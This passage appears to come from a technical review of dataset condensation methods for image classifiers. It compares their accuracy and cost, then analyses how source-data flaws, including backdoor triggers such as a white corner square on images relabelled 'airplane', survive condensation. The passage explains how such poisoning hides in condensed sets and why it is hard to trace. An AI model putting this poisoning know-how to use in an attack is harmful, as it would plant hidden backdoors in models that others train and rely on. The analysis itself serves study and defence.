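Like Wang and colleagues' original method, step 3 requires the derivative of a gradient, but it does not work backwards through earlier training steps. The network still has to train on the condensed set repeatedly. Zhao and Bilen report that to make 50 images per class, the method updates the images 50,000 times and trains networks on them for 500,000 epochs.

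The distance $D$ adds up a separate comparison for each output of each layer. If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the real and synthetic gradients of the weights leading to output $i$ of a layer, that layer contributes

$$d(A,B)=\sum_i\left(1-\frac{A_i\cdot B_i}{\|A_i\|\,\|B_i\|}\right).$$

Each term is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. Zhao and colleagues found that this worked better than joining all the gradients into one long list.

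Models trained on 1, 10 and 50 condensed images per class reached 28.3%, 44.9% and 53.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, training on one condensed image per digit gave 91.7% accuracy, compared with 99.6% for the full dataset. DSA then added the shared random distortions that distribution matching later adopted. These raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class by about seven points.

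### Badly predicted images count more

In a supplement to their distribution-matching paper, Zhao and Bilen work out what gradient matching compares in the last layer of a network. This layer multiplies an image's features $e_i$ by a list of weights $w_j$ for each class $j$, which gives a score $w_j\cdot e_i$. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_{i,j}=\frac{\exp(w_j\cdot e_i)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k\cdot e_i)}.$$

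For an image of class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $J_i=-\log p_{i,y}$. Its derivative with respect to the weights for class $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial w_j}=\begin{cases}(p_{i,y}-1)\,e_i & \text{if } j=y,\\ p_{i,j}\,e_i & \text{if } j\neq y.\end{cases}$$

The gradient for each image is therefore its list of features multiplied by a single number. For a batch of $N$ images from class $y$, the average gradient of that class's own weights is

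$$g_y=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_{i,y})\,e_i.$$

This is a weighted average of the features, in which each image's weight is one minus the probability the network gives its label. If the network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one cat photograph and 0.1 for another, their weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so the second counts nine times as much as the first. Distribution matching would weight them equally.

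If an untrained network gives each of ten classes the same probability, every image has a weight of 0.9 for its own class and 0.1 for each of the others. Because these weights are constant, matching the last layer's gradients is equivalent to matching mean features.

The choice of distance still matters. In the worked example for distribution matching, the real features had mean (2,2) and the synthetic ones started with mean (1,0). The cosine of the angle between these means is about 0.71, so each output would contribute about 0.29 to the gradient-matching loss. Moving the synthetic mean to (1,1) would reduce this to zero, because (1,1) and (2,2) point the same way, but the distribution-matching loss would still be 2.

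The weighting affects which flaws the condensed set picks up. Suppose the source data contain a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". Once the network can recognise dogs, it gives this photograph a low probability of being a cat. The photograph then contributes more to the last layer's gradient than most correctly labelled photographs of cats do.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization*, extend this analysis to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. For a filter with weights $w$, the gradient is

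$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w}=\sum_i a_i h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the patch of features under the filter at position $i$, and $a_i$ is the sensitivity of the loss to the filter's output there. This is again a weighted sum of features, in which the patches that most affect the loss count most. Because it adds up all the positions, it reflects which patterns an image contains more than where they are.

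Kim and colleagues suggest that this is why gradient matching often produces better images than matching plain features. The weighting favours content relevant to the label, and ignoring position may help with photographs whose subject is off-centre. They do not test this conjecture separately.

They also found that in the usual procedure the network soon overfits, because it trains on the very small condensed set. Its gradient on the synthetic images then shrinks towards zero while its gradient on real images grows. This makes the two gradients hard to compare, especially with a distance that takes their lengths into account. The images and the network also depend on each other, which complicates the optimisation.

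IDC, the revised method, instead trains the network on real images with stronger distortions. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, networks trained for about ten epochs produced the best condensed sets. The gradients were also larger early in training than later.

IDC also splits each stored image into several training images, as IDM and M3D later did for distribution matching. Kim and colleagues had noticed that 48 images of 16 by 16 pixels gave a similar matching loss to 12 images of 32 by 32, which take up the same space, even though they had shrunk the smaller images only after condensation. In their tests, the full method was 10 to 20 points more accurate than the best earlier methods at the same storage size.

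### Trajectory matching

Gradient matching compares one training step at a time, so small errors can build up when a model later trains on the condensed images for many steps. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* compares longer stretches of training. Before condensing CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 200 networks on it and saved each network's weights after every epoch. They call each saved sequence an expert trajectory.

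The procedure then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a trajectory and a starting point $t$ at random, and copy the saved weights $\theta^*_t$ into a new network.
2. Train this network for $N$ steps on the synthetic images, which gives weights $\hat\theta_{t+N}$.
3. Look up the weights $\theta^*_{t+M}$ that the expert reached after $M$ steps on real images, where $M$ is much larger than $N$.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of weights, work backwards through the $N$ steps, and adjust the synthetic pixels and the learning rate.

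The loss is the squared distance to the expert's later weights, divided by the squared distance that the expert itself travelled:

$$L=\frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_t-\theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}.$$

A network that stays at its starting weights has a loss of 1, and one that exactly reaches the expert's weights has a loss of 0. If the new network ends up one unit away from the expert, the loss is 0.01 when the expert travelled ten units, but 1 when it travelled only one. Without the division, late stretches of training would have little influence, because the weights barely move by then.

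This brings back some of the computational burden of the original nested method, because the program has to work backwards through all $N$ steps. The method also cannot condense one class at a time, since the experts were trained on all the classes together. To save memory, it uses a small batch of synthetic images at each step instead of the whole set.

On CIFAR-10, the method reached 46.3%, 65.3% and 71.6% accuracy with 1, 10 and 50 images per class. The gain over DSA was largest with one image per class, at 17.5 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the method reached 28.0% with 50 images per class, compared with 37.6% for the same kind of network trained on the full data.

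The team's other tests support matching longer stretches of training. On CIFAR-100 with one image per class, matching a single synthetic step generally gave worse results, and the best settings used fairly large values of both $N$ and $M$. The team also tested how close synthetic images could bring a network to the weights it would have after many steps on real data. Their images brought it closer than DSA's did, and the difference grew with the number of steps.

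Recording the CIFAR experts took about eight hours on a graphics processor. Each trajectory takes up about 60 megabytes, so all 200 need roughly 12 gigabytes, or 80 times the size of the uncompressed training set. However, the same recordings can be used to make condensed sets of any size.

A condensed image of one class also depends on which other classes are in the dataset. The team condensed the same photographs of bananas as part of two ImageNet subsets, one of fruits and one of yellow things. The condensed banana was noticeably greener in the yellow set. Colour helps tell a banana from a strawberry, but not from other yellow objects, so the experts probably relied on different features in each subset.

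The result also depends on which part of the trajectories the method copies. The original version starts matching only before a set point in training, because the weights change little late in training. Difficulty-aligned trajectory matching (DATM), a later variant, adjusts the range it matches to the size of the condensed set. Networks tend to learn simple, common patterns first and harder details later. A very small condensed set has room only for the simple patterns, so DATM matches early training. For larger sets, it also matches later parts.

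Research on what condensed images contain supports the same conclusion. Liu and Du cite Yang and colleagues, who found that models trained on condensed data resemble models whose training on real data stopped early.

Other variants mainly reduce instability or the computing resources required. According to Liu and Du, TESLA calculates the gradient in batches so it does not have to keep the whole sequence of training steps in memory, and it adds soft labels from a trained network. MCT replaces the winding path of ordinary training with a straight line and needs only two saved points per trajectory.

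### Kernel inducing points

Kernel inducing points (KIP) avoids nested training by replacing the neural network with kernel ridge regression, a model whose solution has an exact formula. This model predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to each training image. Nguyen, Novak and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks*, minimise the loss

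$$L(X_S,y_S)=\frac{1}{2}\left\|y_T-K_{TS}\,(K_{SS}+\lambda I)^{-1}y_S\right\|^2.$$

Here $X_S$ and $y_S$ are the condensed images and their labels, and $y_T$ are the labels of the real images. The table $K_{SS}$ contains the similarity of every pair of condensed images, and $K_{TS}$ contains the similarity of each real image to each condensed one. The small positive number $\lambda$ keeps the solution stable. Everything after the minus sign is the fully trained model's prediction for the real images.

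A case with single numbers in place of images shows how this works. Let the similarity of two inputs be their product, and let $\lambda=1$. A model trained on one condensed example, with input 1 and label 1, predicts

$$\frac{2\cdot1}{1\cdot1+1}\cdot1=1$$

for a real input of 2. If the real label is 2, the loss is $\frac12(2-1)^2=0.5$. Changing the condensed label from 1 to 2 doubles the prediction and brings the loss to zero. Changing the condensed input would also alter the prediction.

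For images, the procedure takes a batch of real examples, calculates the loss, and adjusts the condensed pixels, and optionally their labels, to lower it. The inner training problem now only requires inverting a matrix with one row per condensed image. The exact formula has also made KIP useful for theoretical work on backdoors.

Nguyen and colleagues measured similarity with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a network trains by gradient descent in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Images that work well for this kernel should therefore also work for ordinary networks that are wide enough.

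Kernel regression on the condensed images reached up to 64.7%, 75.6% and 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1, 10 and 50 images per class. Ordinary networks with 1,024-channel layers reached only 49.9%, 62.7% and 68.6% when trained on the condensed images. On CIFAR-100 with ten images per class, the network reached 28.3%, more than 17 points below kernel regression.

Narrower networks did even worse. When the trajectory-matching team trained the standard 128-channel network on KIP's CIFAR-10 images, it reached 38.3%, 57.6% and 65.8% accuracy. This fits the theory, which predicts that the gap closes as networks get wider. The images are also somewhat specific to the kernel used to make them. Nguyen and colleagues found that images made with one kernel gave lower accuracy when used with another, and that drawing a kernel at random from several at each step made the images more robust.

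The main obstacle is the amount of computation. A full pass over CIFAR-10 with 500 condensed images involves 25 million pairs of real and condensed images, and calculating the similarity of each pair takes a long time. Nguyen and colleagues distributed the work over hundreds of processors and used thousands of processor hours. Zhao and Bilen point out that distribution matching takes dozens of minutes on a single processor. It also did slightly better on CIFAR-100 with ten images per class (29.7%), using a much narrower network.

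Nguyen and colleagues also tested a simpler method, Label Solve, which keeps a set of real images unchanged and calculates the best labels for them. Kernel regression on this data reached 53.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class and 65.9% with 50. Ordinary wide networks trained on the same images and labels reached 49.3% and 62.0%. DSA, which optimises the images but not the labels, had reached 52.1% and 60.6% with a narrower network. Real images with calculated labels could thus work about as well as the leading synthetic images of the time.

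### Methods for ImageNet

These methods were too slow or used too much memory for ImageNet-1K at its usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. SRe2L, from 2023, divides the work into separate stages so that no training problem sits inside another. Liu and Du describe the three stages:

1. Squeeze: train a network, the teacher, on the source data.
2. Recover: adjust the synthetic images until the teacher recognises them as their intended classes and they produce similar statistics inside it.
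3. Relabel: have the teacher assign soft labels to the finished images.

The statistics come from batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales features using their mean and variance. During training, each of these layers keeps a running average of both. In outline, the loss in the second stage is

$$\ell(S,\theta)+\alpha\sum_l\Big(\|\mu_l(S)-\mu_l\|^2+\|\sigma_l^2(S)-\sigma_l^2\|^2\Big),$$

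where $\theta$ is the teacher's fixed weights, $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the averages stored in layer $l$, $\mu_l(S)$ and $\sigma_l^2(S)$ are the same quantities for a batch of synthetic images, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

This resembles distribution matching, except that SRe2L matches variances as well as means, and its stored statistics describe the whole dataset rather than each class separately. The differences between a synthetic frog and a synthetic ship therefore come mostly from what the teacher has learned about the two classes. Everything the condensed set takes from the source data passes through the teacher, including any mistakes the teacher has learned.

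Some later methods use more than one teacher. G-VBSM matches the statistics of several network designs, and CV-DD combines several trained networks, giving the better ones more influence. EDC starts from real images and matches statistics by category. CDA makes the image crops harder as optimisation proceeds, and it condensed ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of the dataset.

RDED builds images from patches of real photographs instead of optimising pixels, and a teacher then provides a soft label for each region. Flaws can enter the condensed set in the pixels as well as through the teacher's labels.

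Other methods generate their images with a diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise. To save computation, these models usually work with a compressed version of the image, called a latent. One method, D4M, converts the real images to latents and groups each class's latents into as many clusters as it needs images for that class. It then steers the diffusion model with the average latent of each cluster, called a prototype.

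In *Dataset Distillation Based on Saliency-Driven Prototype Alignment* (2026), Zou, Cai and colleagues observe that such prototypes often include a good deal of irrelevant background. They train several small classifiers on the latents and identify the regions that most affect the classifiers' decisions. If enough of the classifiers agree on a region, the method strengthens it:

$$\tilde z=\beta z+\alpha\,(z\odot R),$$

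where $z$ is the latent, $R$ is 1 in the chosen regions and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies position by position, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed numbers. Clustering then works on these altered latents.

The method also avoids prototypes that are too easy or too hard. If a classifier gives a prototype's class a probability outside the range 0.4 to 0.7, the method adjusts the prototype until the probability falls within that range. The diffusion model does not change.

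Because the generator has trained on other images, it can add details that were never in the source data. This helps it make realistic pictures from a few prototypes, but a flaw in the condensed set may also come from the generator's training data instead of the source data.

### The dispute over soft labels

The most prominent results on ImageNet-1K usually rely on soft labels from a teacher, a network trained on the full source data. A model trained on the condensed images therefore also learns from the teacher, which makes it difficult to tell how much the images themselves contribute.

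The comparison by Dey and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that SRe2L's synthetic images contribute little. With abundant soft labels, random real photographs trained a better model than those images did. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, which Liu and Du also report, soft labels from networks that had stopped training early had a structure that helped other models learn from little data.

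Soft labels also take up space. On ImageNet-1K, each label contains 1,000 probabilities, and each new crop of an image needs its own. Liu and Du cite an estimate that the labels can take up more than 30 times as much storage as the condensed images. Comparisons that count only images per class omit this storage.

Supporters of condensation can reply that labels are a legitimate part of a condensed set, as long as comparisons count them. Some researchers have worked on reducing the storage that labels need. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, optimise the images of each class together to make them more varied, and find that they can then discard many of the soft labels at random. This answers the complaint about storage, but it does not show that synthetic images are better than real ones.

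Evidence that newer methods make better images would be a stronger reply. Zou and colleagues compared methods on ImageNet-1K with 50 images per class and soft labels. A ResNet-18 reached 46.8% accuracy with SRe2L, 55.2% with D4M, 58.0% with EDC, 60.2% with a diffusion method called MGD³ and 61.9% with their own method. Training on the full data gave 69.8%.

However, their soft-label comparison does not include random real photographs. Dey and colleagues measured 58.1% accuracy for such photographs, which would beat D4M and equal EDC. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because the teams report different accuracies for SRe2L, but the gap between the best synthetic images and random photographs may be only a few points.

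Tests with ordinary labels give better evidence about the images. On ImageNette with ten images per class, Zou and colleagues report accuracies of 54.2% for random photographs, 66.4% for MGD³ and 67.9% for MGD³ with their changes. With 50 images per class, the accuracies are 76.1%, 79.5% and 80.9%. The newer images are better than random photographs even without a teacher's labels, but the advantage shrinks as the sets grow.

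They found larger gains on ImageWoof, a harder subset with ten breeds of dog. With 50 images per class, a ten-layer ResNet reached 47.2% accuracy on random photographs and 61.5% on their condensed set. But both subsets have only ten classes. On the full ImageNet-1K with ordinary labels, Mittal and colleagues found that the best coreset beat all seven condensation methods they tested. The newest diffusion methods may do better on the full dataset, but Zou and colleagues report results with ordinary labels only for subsets of it.

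### Comparing the methods

A condensed set is more useful if it also works for networks other than the one used to make it. "Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories" tests this on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class. For networks trained on images condensed by trajectory matching, accuracy fell from 64.3% with the small convolutional network to 46.4% with a ResNet. For DSA, it fell from 52.1% to 42.8%. Trajectory matching was still more accurate with the ResNet, but it lost nearly twice as many points, and DSA was slightly more accurate with AlexNet, an older design.

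Methods that use a teacher show the opposite pattern on ImageNet-1K, with larger downstream networks doing better. A ResNet-18 trained on Zou and colleagues' images reached 61.9% accuracy, and a ResNet-101 reached 67.6%. These results are weaker evidence of how well the images transfer, because larger networks also do better on real data and all of these models learned from soft labels.

Processing times are also hard to compare. Zou and colleagues report 4.44 seconds per image on ImageNette for their method and 0.60 for MGD³. Most of the difference probably comes from the half hour needed to train the small classifiers. On ImageWoof, where MGD³'s generator needs extra training, their method was faster overall, taking 22 minutes compared with 35.

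In the table below, the times for distribution and gradient matching are for 500 CIFAR-10 images. The transfer column shows percentage accuracy on the first network and then on the second. For CIFAR-10, these are the small convolutional network and a ResNet, with 50 images per class for distribution matching and ten for the others. For ImageNet-1K, they are a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-101, with 50 images per class and soft labels. The last column shows accuracy on ImageWoof with 50 images per class and ordinary labels, as listed by Zou and colleagues in 2026. KIP's transfer figures may understate its performance, since the paper they come from elsewhere reports 57.6% for KIP's images on the small network.

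| Method | What it matches | Processing time | Transfer | ImageWoof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | – | – | – | 47.2 |
| Distribution matching | Average features | Under 20 minutes | CIFAR-10: 65.2 → 57.0 | 47.1 |
| Gradient matching | Gradients of the weights | 15 hours (DSA) | CIFAR-10: 52.1 → 42.8 (DSA) | 48.3 (IDC) |
| Trajectory matching | Weights after many steps | 8 hours for the experts, plus condensation | CIFAR-10: 64.3 → 46.4 | – |
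| KIP | Predictions of kernel regression | Thousands of hours | CIFAR-10: 47.6 → 36.8 | – |
| SRe2L | A teacher's statistics and classes | – | ImageNet-1K: 46.8 → 60.8 | – |
| MGD³ | Clusters of latents | 35 minutes (ImageWoof) | ImageNet-1K: 60.2 → 67.7 | 56.5 |
| Zou and colleagues | Clusters of latents, with key regions strengthened | 22 minutes (ImageWoof) | ImageNet-1K: 61.9 → 67.6 | 61.5 |

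## Why do flaws in the source data pass into the condensed set?

Flaws pass into a condensed set because every condensation method uses the source data as its standard. The loss measures how far the condensed set is from some property of the source data, regardless of whether good or bad examples produced that property. Copying a flaw therefore lowers the loss, just as copying useful content does. Some flaws still don't carry over, mainly because a few synthetic images cannot reproduce everything and a rare flaw has little effect on the loss.

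### The source data as the standard

Training images with wrong labels or pasted white squares do not come from the real distribution $P$, on which the final model should do well. They affect the condensed set through the substitute that each method computes from the source data $T$. Average features, gradients and expert weights all depend on the bad images in $T$ as well as the good ones. KIP and the original method of Wang and colleagues treat even the wrong labels in $T$ as correct. The teacher in SRe2L and the networks behind the classification losses in IDM and DANCE also train on $T$.

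For distribution matching, a short calculation gives the price of leaving a flaw out. Suppose a share $p$ of the images in a class are corrupt, with mean features $\mu_B$, and the clean images have mean features $\mu_A$. The mean of the whole class is $(1-p)\mu_A+p\mu_B$. A condensed set that contained only the clean content would have mean $\mu_A$, and its loss would be

$$\big\|(1-p)\mu_A+p\mu_B-\mu_A\big\|^2=p^2\,\|\mu_B-\mu_A\|^2.$$

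A condensed set that reproduces the flaw in the same proportion as the source data has a loss of zero. A clean set is therefore never the best solution, unless the corrupt images have the same mean features as the clean ones. However, the clean set's loss is only $p^2$ times the squared distance between the two means, where $p$ is the corrupt fraction of the class. If 10% of the class is corrupt, the loss is 1% of that squared distance, and if 1% is corrupt, it is 0.01%.

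A model trained directly on the source data would also learn from its flaws, but condensation changes how strongly a flaw appears and how easy it is to find.

### An example with 500 marked images

In a hypothetical attack, an attacker pastes a white square into the same corner of 50 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and labels all 500 as airplanes. These images make up 1% of the training set. The airplane class keeps its own 5,000 images and gains 450 from the other classes, so 9.2% of its 5,450 images have the square. The other nine classes are left with 4,950 images each, none with the square.

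Let one feature be the brightness of that corner, on a scale where an ordinary corner reads 0 and the white square reads 1. The mean of this feature for the airplane class is $500/5450\approx0.092$. Suppose the ten synthetic airplanes start without any mark. The gradient for each of them is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=-\frac{2}{10}(0.092-0)\approx-0.018.$$

Because the feature is linear, the gradient is the same for all ten images. With a learning rate of 1, the value Zhao and Bilen used for sets of this size, each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap. After 20 steps, about 1% of the original gap is left, and every synthetic airplane has a faint mark of 0.092. If the corner normally has a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, the mark makes it about 12 levels brighter.

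The relabelled images also keep their original content, so about 8% of the images in the airplane class now show frogs, ships and other things. The class mean shifts towards those as well, which means the same calculation applies to mislabelled images that have no white square.

Matching class by class makes the flaw more harmful because it ties the mark to one label. If the method matched a single mean for the whole dataset, the mark would have a strength of 0.01 in all 100 synthetic images and would not help a model predict the label. With class-by-class matching, the mark is nine times as strong in the airplanes and absent from the other classes. A model trained on these images can learn to associate the mark with the label "airplane", and a backdoor requires this association. *SNEAKDOOR* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses class-by-class matching this way by mixing marked images into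 one class and condensing only that class again.

### The effect of the starting images

Zhao and Bilen's method starts from random real images, which gives the mark a second way in. The chance that at least one of ten random images from the poisoned airplane class carries the mark is

$$1-(1-0.092)^{10}\approx62\%.$$

The chance of exactly one marked image is about 39%, and the chance of two or more is about 23%.

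What happens next has an exact solution if all features are linear. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022), in *Privacy for Free*, proved that the synthetic images then end up with the same mean as the source images. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, write the result for each synthetic image as

$$s_i=s_i'-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j'+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j,$$

where $s_i'$ is the starting image, $m$ is the number of synthetic images and $n$ is the number of source images in the class. Every image shifts by the same amount, the difference between the source mean and the starting mean.

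Suppose one of the ten starting airplanes is marked. The starting mean of the corner feature is 0.1 and the source mean is 0.092, so the feature shifts by about −0.01 in every image. The marked image keeps a mark of 0.99, and the other nine end slightly below zero. With two marked starting images, the shift is −0.11, which leaves both with marks of 0.89. The even, faint mark appears only if no starting image is marked or if the procedure starts from noise.

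All these results have the same mean, so a linear feature cannot distinguish between them. Nonlinear features can, but they may not help a faint mark survive. Suppose a feature is 0 when the corner brightness is below 0.5 and equals the brightness minus 0.5 otherwise. Its value is 0.5 for marked images and 0 for unmarked ones, so the source mean is about 0.046. If no synthetic image starts with a mark, the feature is 0 for all ten. The loss is not zero, but a slight change in brightness would leave the feature at 0, so the gradient is zero and the mark never appears. If one image starts with a mark, the synthetic mean is 0.05, and matching only lowers that image's corner brightness from 1 to about 0.96.

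Real networks have many features with different thresholds, so their behaviour may fall anywhere between these cases. Carlini and colleagues argue that the linear theory is uninformative about condensation in practice, because the shift from random real starting images is usually tiny and could hardly improve a training set. Dong and colleagues address the general concern about linearity with an analysis of two-layer networks and measurements on convolutional ones, in which the means still roughly coincide. This supports the claim that the average flaw passes into the condensed set, but not any prediction about how it is spread over the images.

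Yang and colleagues state that a fixed trigger tends to degrade during condensation. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the procedure compresses the information and because some of the trigger may act like noise in the gradient steps. It takes experiments to find out how often a faint or partial trigger still produces a working backdoor.

### How other methods pass on a flaw

Gradient matching can give corrupt images more influence than their number suggests, because badly predicted images count more in the last layer's gradient. Suppose a partly trained network recognises ordinary objects but has not yet learned what the white square means. It gives the label "airplane" a probability of 0.8 for each of the 5,000 real airplanes and 0.1 for each of the 450 relabelled images. Their weights (one minus these probabilities) are 0.2 and 0.9, so the relabelled images account for

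$$\frac{450\times0.9}{450\times0.9+5000\times0.2}\approx29\%$$

of the total weight, although they make up only 8% of the class.

This extra influence should fade once the network learns the flaw. In the original version of gradient matching, the network trains on the condensed set between rounds. If that set already contains a usable mark, the network learns to associate it with airplanes, gives the marked images a higher probability and so reduces their weight. Gradient matching thus pushes hardest for flaws that the condensed set does not yet teach. (This reasoning covers only the last layer, and other layers may behave differently.)

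With trajectory matching, a flaw has to change the weights of the expert networks to pass into the condensed set. If the experts learn the backdoor, their weights move in a direction that clean training would not produce, and the synthetic images have to reproduce that movement to lower the loss. DATM matches early training for small condensed sets, so a flaw that the experts learn late may not pass into a small set but may pass into a larger one. The experts train on all classes together, so the 9.2% share of the airplane class has no special role here.

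A teacher can pass on a flaw in several ways. SRe2L adjusts its images until the teacher classifies them as the intended class, so if the teacher has learned to link white squares with airplanes, white squares may appear in the synthetic airplanes. The stored statistics can also carry the flaw, but more weakly, because they cover the whole dataset and only 1% of its images are marked. The teacher's soft labels can pass it on too. If RDED selects a patch containing the white square, a backdoored teacher will tend to label it as an airplane.

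But a teacher can correct a flaw it did not learn. Suppose the source data contain a few photographs of dogs labelled "cat", and the teacher still classifies them as dogs. If one of those photographs ends up in the condensed set, the teacher's label replaces the wrong one. A systematic error is less likely to disappear this way, because the teacher had many consistent examples to learn it from.

### Why no one can trace a flaw and delete it

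Each synthetic image in a condensed set combines information from thousands of source images, so if one source photograph is bad, there is usually no single synthetic image to delete. In an ordinary training set or a coreset, the owner can delete the bad photograph itself.

In the linear example without marked starting images, each source image contributes 1/5,450 of its pixel values to every synthetic airplane. Removing one source image would change a pixel's brightness by at most $255/5449\approx0.05$ levels. Image files usually store brightness in whole numbers, so rounding would often hide this change. Together, however, the 500 marked images make the corner measurably brighter, by about 12 levels.

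Deleting synthetic images does not help either. If you delete one of the ten airplane images, the other nine still have a mark of 0.092, and deleting all ten would leave the model with no airplanes to learn from.

The source data also cannot be reconstructed from the condensed set, because many different source sets have the same mean. In the earlier worked example, the real images had features (1,0), (3,2) and (2,4). Three images each with features (2,2) would have produced the same synthetic images. Random networks provide many means to compare, but ten synthetic images still contain far fewer numbers than 5,450 real ones.

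Dong and colleagues present this loss of detail as an advantage for privacy. They show that a source image not used as a starting image has a weight proportional to $1/|T|$, where $|T|$ is the number of source images in the class. A small weight makes both a person's photograph and a poisoned image hard to find. The argument depends on the size of the class, because in a class with only two source images, each has a weight of one half.

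Flaws are even harder to trace through methods that train networks during condensation. *Private Set Generation with Discriminative Information* (2022) notes that the effect of an individual example is hard to quantify in the original nested method. Each source image influences a long series of updates, and every update affects the ones that follow. The paper raises this as an obstacle to formal privacy guarantees, but it would also hinder anyone trying to trace a flaw.

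Visual inspection of the condensed images may reveal little about flaws in the source data. Liu and colleagues report that the small white square they added to the source data was indistinguishable in the condensed images. Chung, Chou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* that this makes poisoning the source data a simple way to hide an attack. The main exception is a flaw in a starting image. If a marked photograph was the starting point for one synthetic airplane, the mark may remain almost at full strength in that image, where someone could see and delete it.

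The reliable way to remove a known flaw is to correct the source data and condense them again. With distribution matching, the owner only has to redo the affected classes, whereas trajectory matching requires training new experts and SRe2L requires training a new teacher. Someone who has only the condensed set cannot do this. Yang and colleagues describe one organisation sharing a condensed set with another because privacy or bandwidth rules out sharing the original.

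### What stops a flaw from passing on

Chung and colleagues developed a theory of when a backdoor survives condensation by KIP, the method that replaces network training with kernel ridge regression. Their theory divides the error of the final model into three parts:

- Conflict loss is the error that arises because clean and corrupt examples disagree.
- Projection loss is the error that arises because the condensed set is too small to hold everything in the source data.
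- The generalisation gap is the difference between the model's loss on new examples and its loss on the source examples.

Let $A$ be the clean source examples and $B$ the corrupt ones, and let $N=N_A+N_B$ be their total number. Write $f_T$ for the kernel model trained on all the source data and $f_S$ for the one trained on the condensed set. The loss is the squared distance between a model's scores and the label, where a label has a 1 for its class and a 0 for every other class. For either group of examples $D$, clean or corrupt, the expected loss on new examples of the same kind is

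$$\frac{1}{N_D}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\|f_S(x)-y\|^2+G_D,$$

where $G_D$ is the generalisation gap. Chung and colleagues then bound the first term:

$$\frac{1}{N_D}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\|f_S(x)-y\|^2\;\le\;\frac{N}{N_D}\big(L_{\text{proj}}+L_{\text{conf}}\big).$$

A model is useful if it has a low loss on clean examples. If its loss on corrupt examples is also low, it has learned the flaw, because it predicts the labels the attacker chose for them.

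A flaw can disappear more easily when the factor $N/N_D$ is large. With 500 marked images among 50,000, the factor is 100 for the marked images and about 1.01 for the clean ones. If $f_S$ has an average loss of 0.001 on all the source data, its average loss on the marked images could be as high as 0.1. The model can misclassify an image only if that image's loss is at least 0.5, so it would assign at least 80% of the marked images to the target class. If the overall average is 0.01, the average on the marked images could be as high as 1, and the model might have learned nothing about the mark.

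#### Conflict loss

The conflict loss is the average loss of $f_T$ on its own training data:

$$L_{\text{conf}}=\frac1N\big\|Y-K(K+N\lambda I)^{-1}Y\big\|^2.$$

Here $Y$ contains the labels, $K$ contains the similarity of every pair of source images, and $\lambda$ is the small number that keeps the solution stable. Chung and colleagues give the example of combining a dataset of dogs and cats with a second dataset in which the labels are swapped, so that no model can fit both.

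A case with two images shows how a mark reduces this conflict. Let the labels be 1 and −1, and let each image have similarity 1 to itself and $k$ to the other. With $N\lambda=0.1$, the formula gives

$$L_{\text{conf}}=\left(\frac{0.1}{1-k+0.1}\right)^2.$$

If the images are identical, their similarity $k$ is 1 and the conflict loss is 1, because the model can only predict 0 for both. If a mark reduces $k$ to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.25, and at $k=0.5$ it is about 0.03. The more a mark changes an image, the more easily the model can learn a separate rule for marked images.

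This suggests that some flaws pass into the condensed set more easily than others. A few photographs of dogs labelled "cat" look much like the many dogs labelled correctly, so the labels conflict and the correct one should usually prevail. Backdoor examples carry a mark that separates them from the rest, so they should conflict less. A biased sample may cause no conflict. If nearly all the photographs of cows show them on grass, few examples contradict the rule that grass indicates a cow. Conflict loss does not depend on condensation, so a flaw that fails because of conflict would also have had little effect on a kernel model trained directly on the source data.

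#### Projection loss

The projection loss measures how closely the best possible condensed set can reproduce the predictions of $f_T$:

$$L_{\text{proj}}=\min_S\;\frac1N\sum_{x\in T}\|f_S(x)-f_T(x)\|^2.$$

Chung and colleagues compare condensation to summarising a 10,000-word article in 100 words. A simple article may lose little, but a complicated one has to lose some content. A kernel model trained on all of CIFAR-10 can compare a new image with 50,000 others, while one trained on 100 condensed images can compare it with only 100.

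Condensation tends to lose rare content first. Suppose 99 source images have features (1,0) and belong to class 1, and one image has features (0,1) and belongs to class 2. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their features, and $\lambda$ is close to zero. The model $f_T$ fits all 100 images. If the condensed set has room for only one image, the best choice is (1,0) with the label of class 1. A model trained on that image gives the right scores for the 99 common images and scores of zero for the rare one. The projection loss is only 0.01, but the loss on the rare image is 1. With a second condensed image, the model could fit the rare image too, so a larger condensed set can preserve more useful detail and more flaws.

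Chung and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the projection loss, but the printed formula has an error. It adds up a separate minimum for each source image, so each image can have a different condensed set. The minimum is zero when that set includes the image, so the bound is always zero, yet the projection loss in the example above is 0.01. They avoid this problem when they use the formula to design triggers, because they apply one fixed condensed set to all the source images.

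#### Generalisation gap

A model may learn the marked source images and still fail on new images with the same mark. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Chung and colleagues' upper limit for this gap is

$$G_D\le2\hat R_D+3L_D\Gamma_D\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N_D}}.$$

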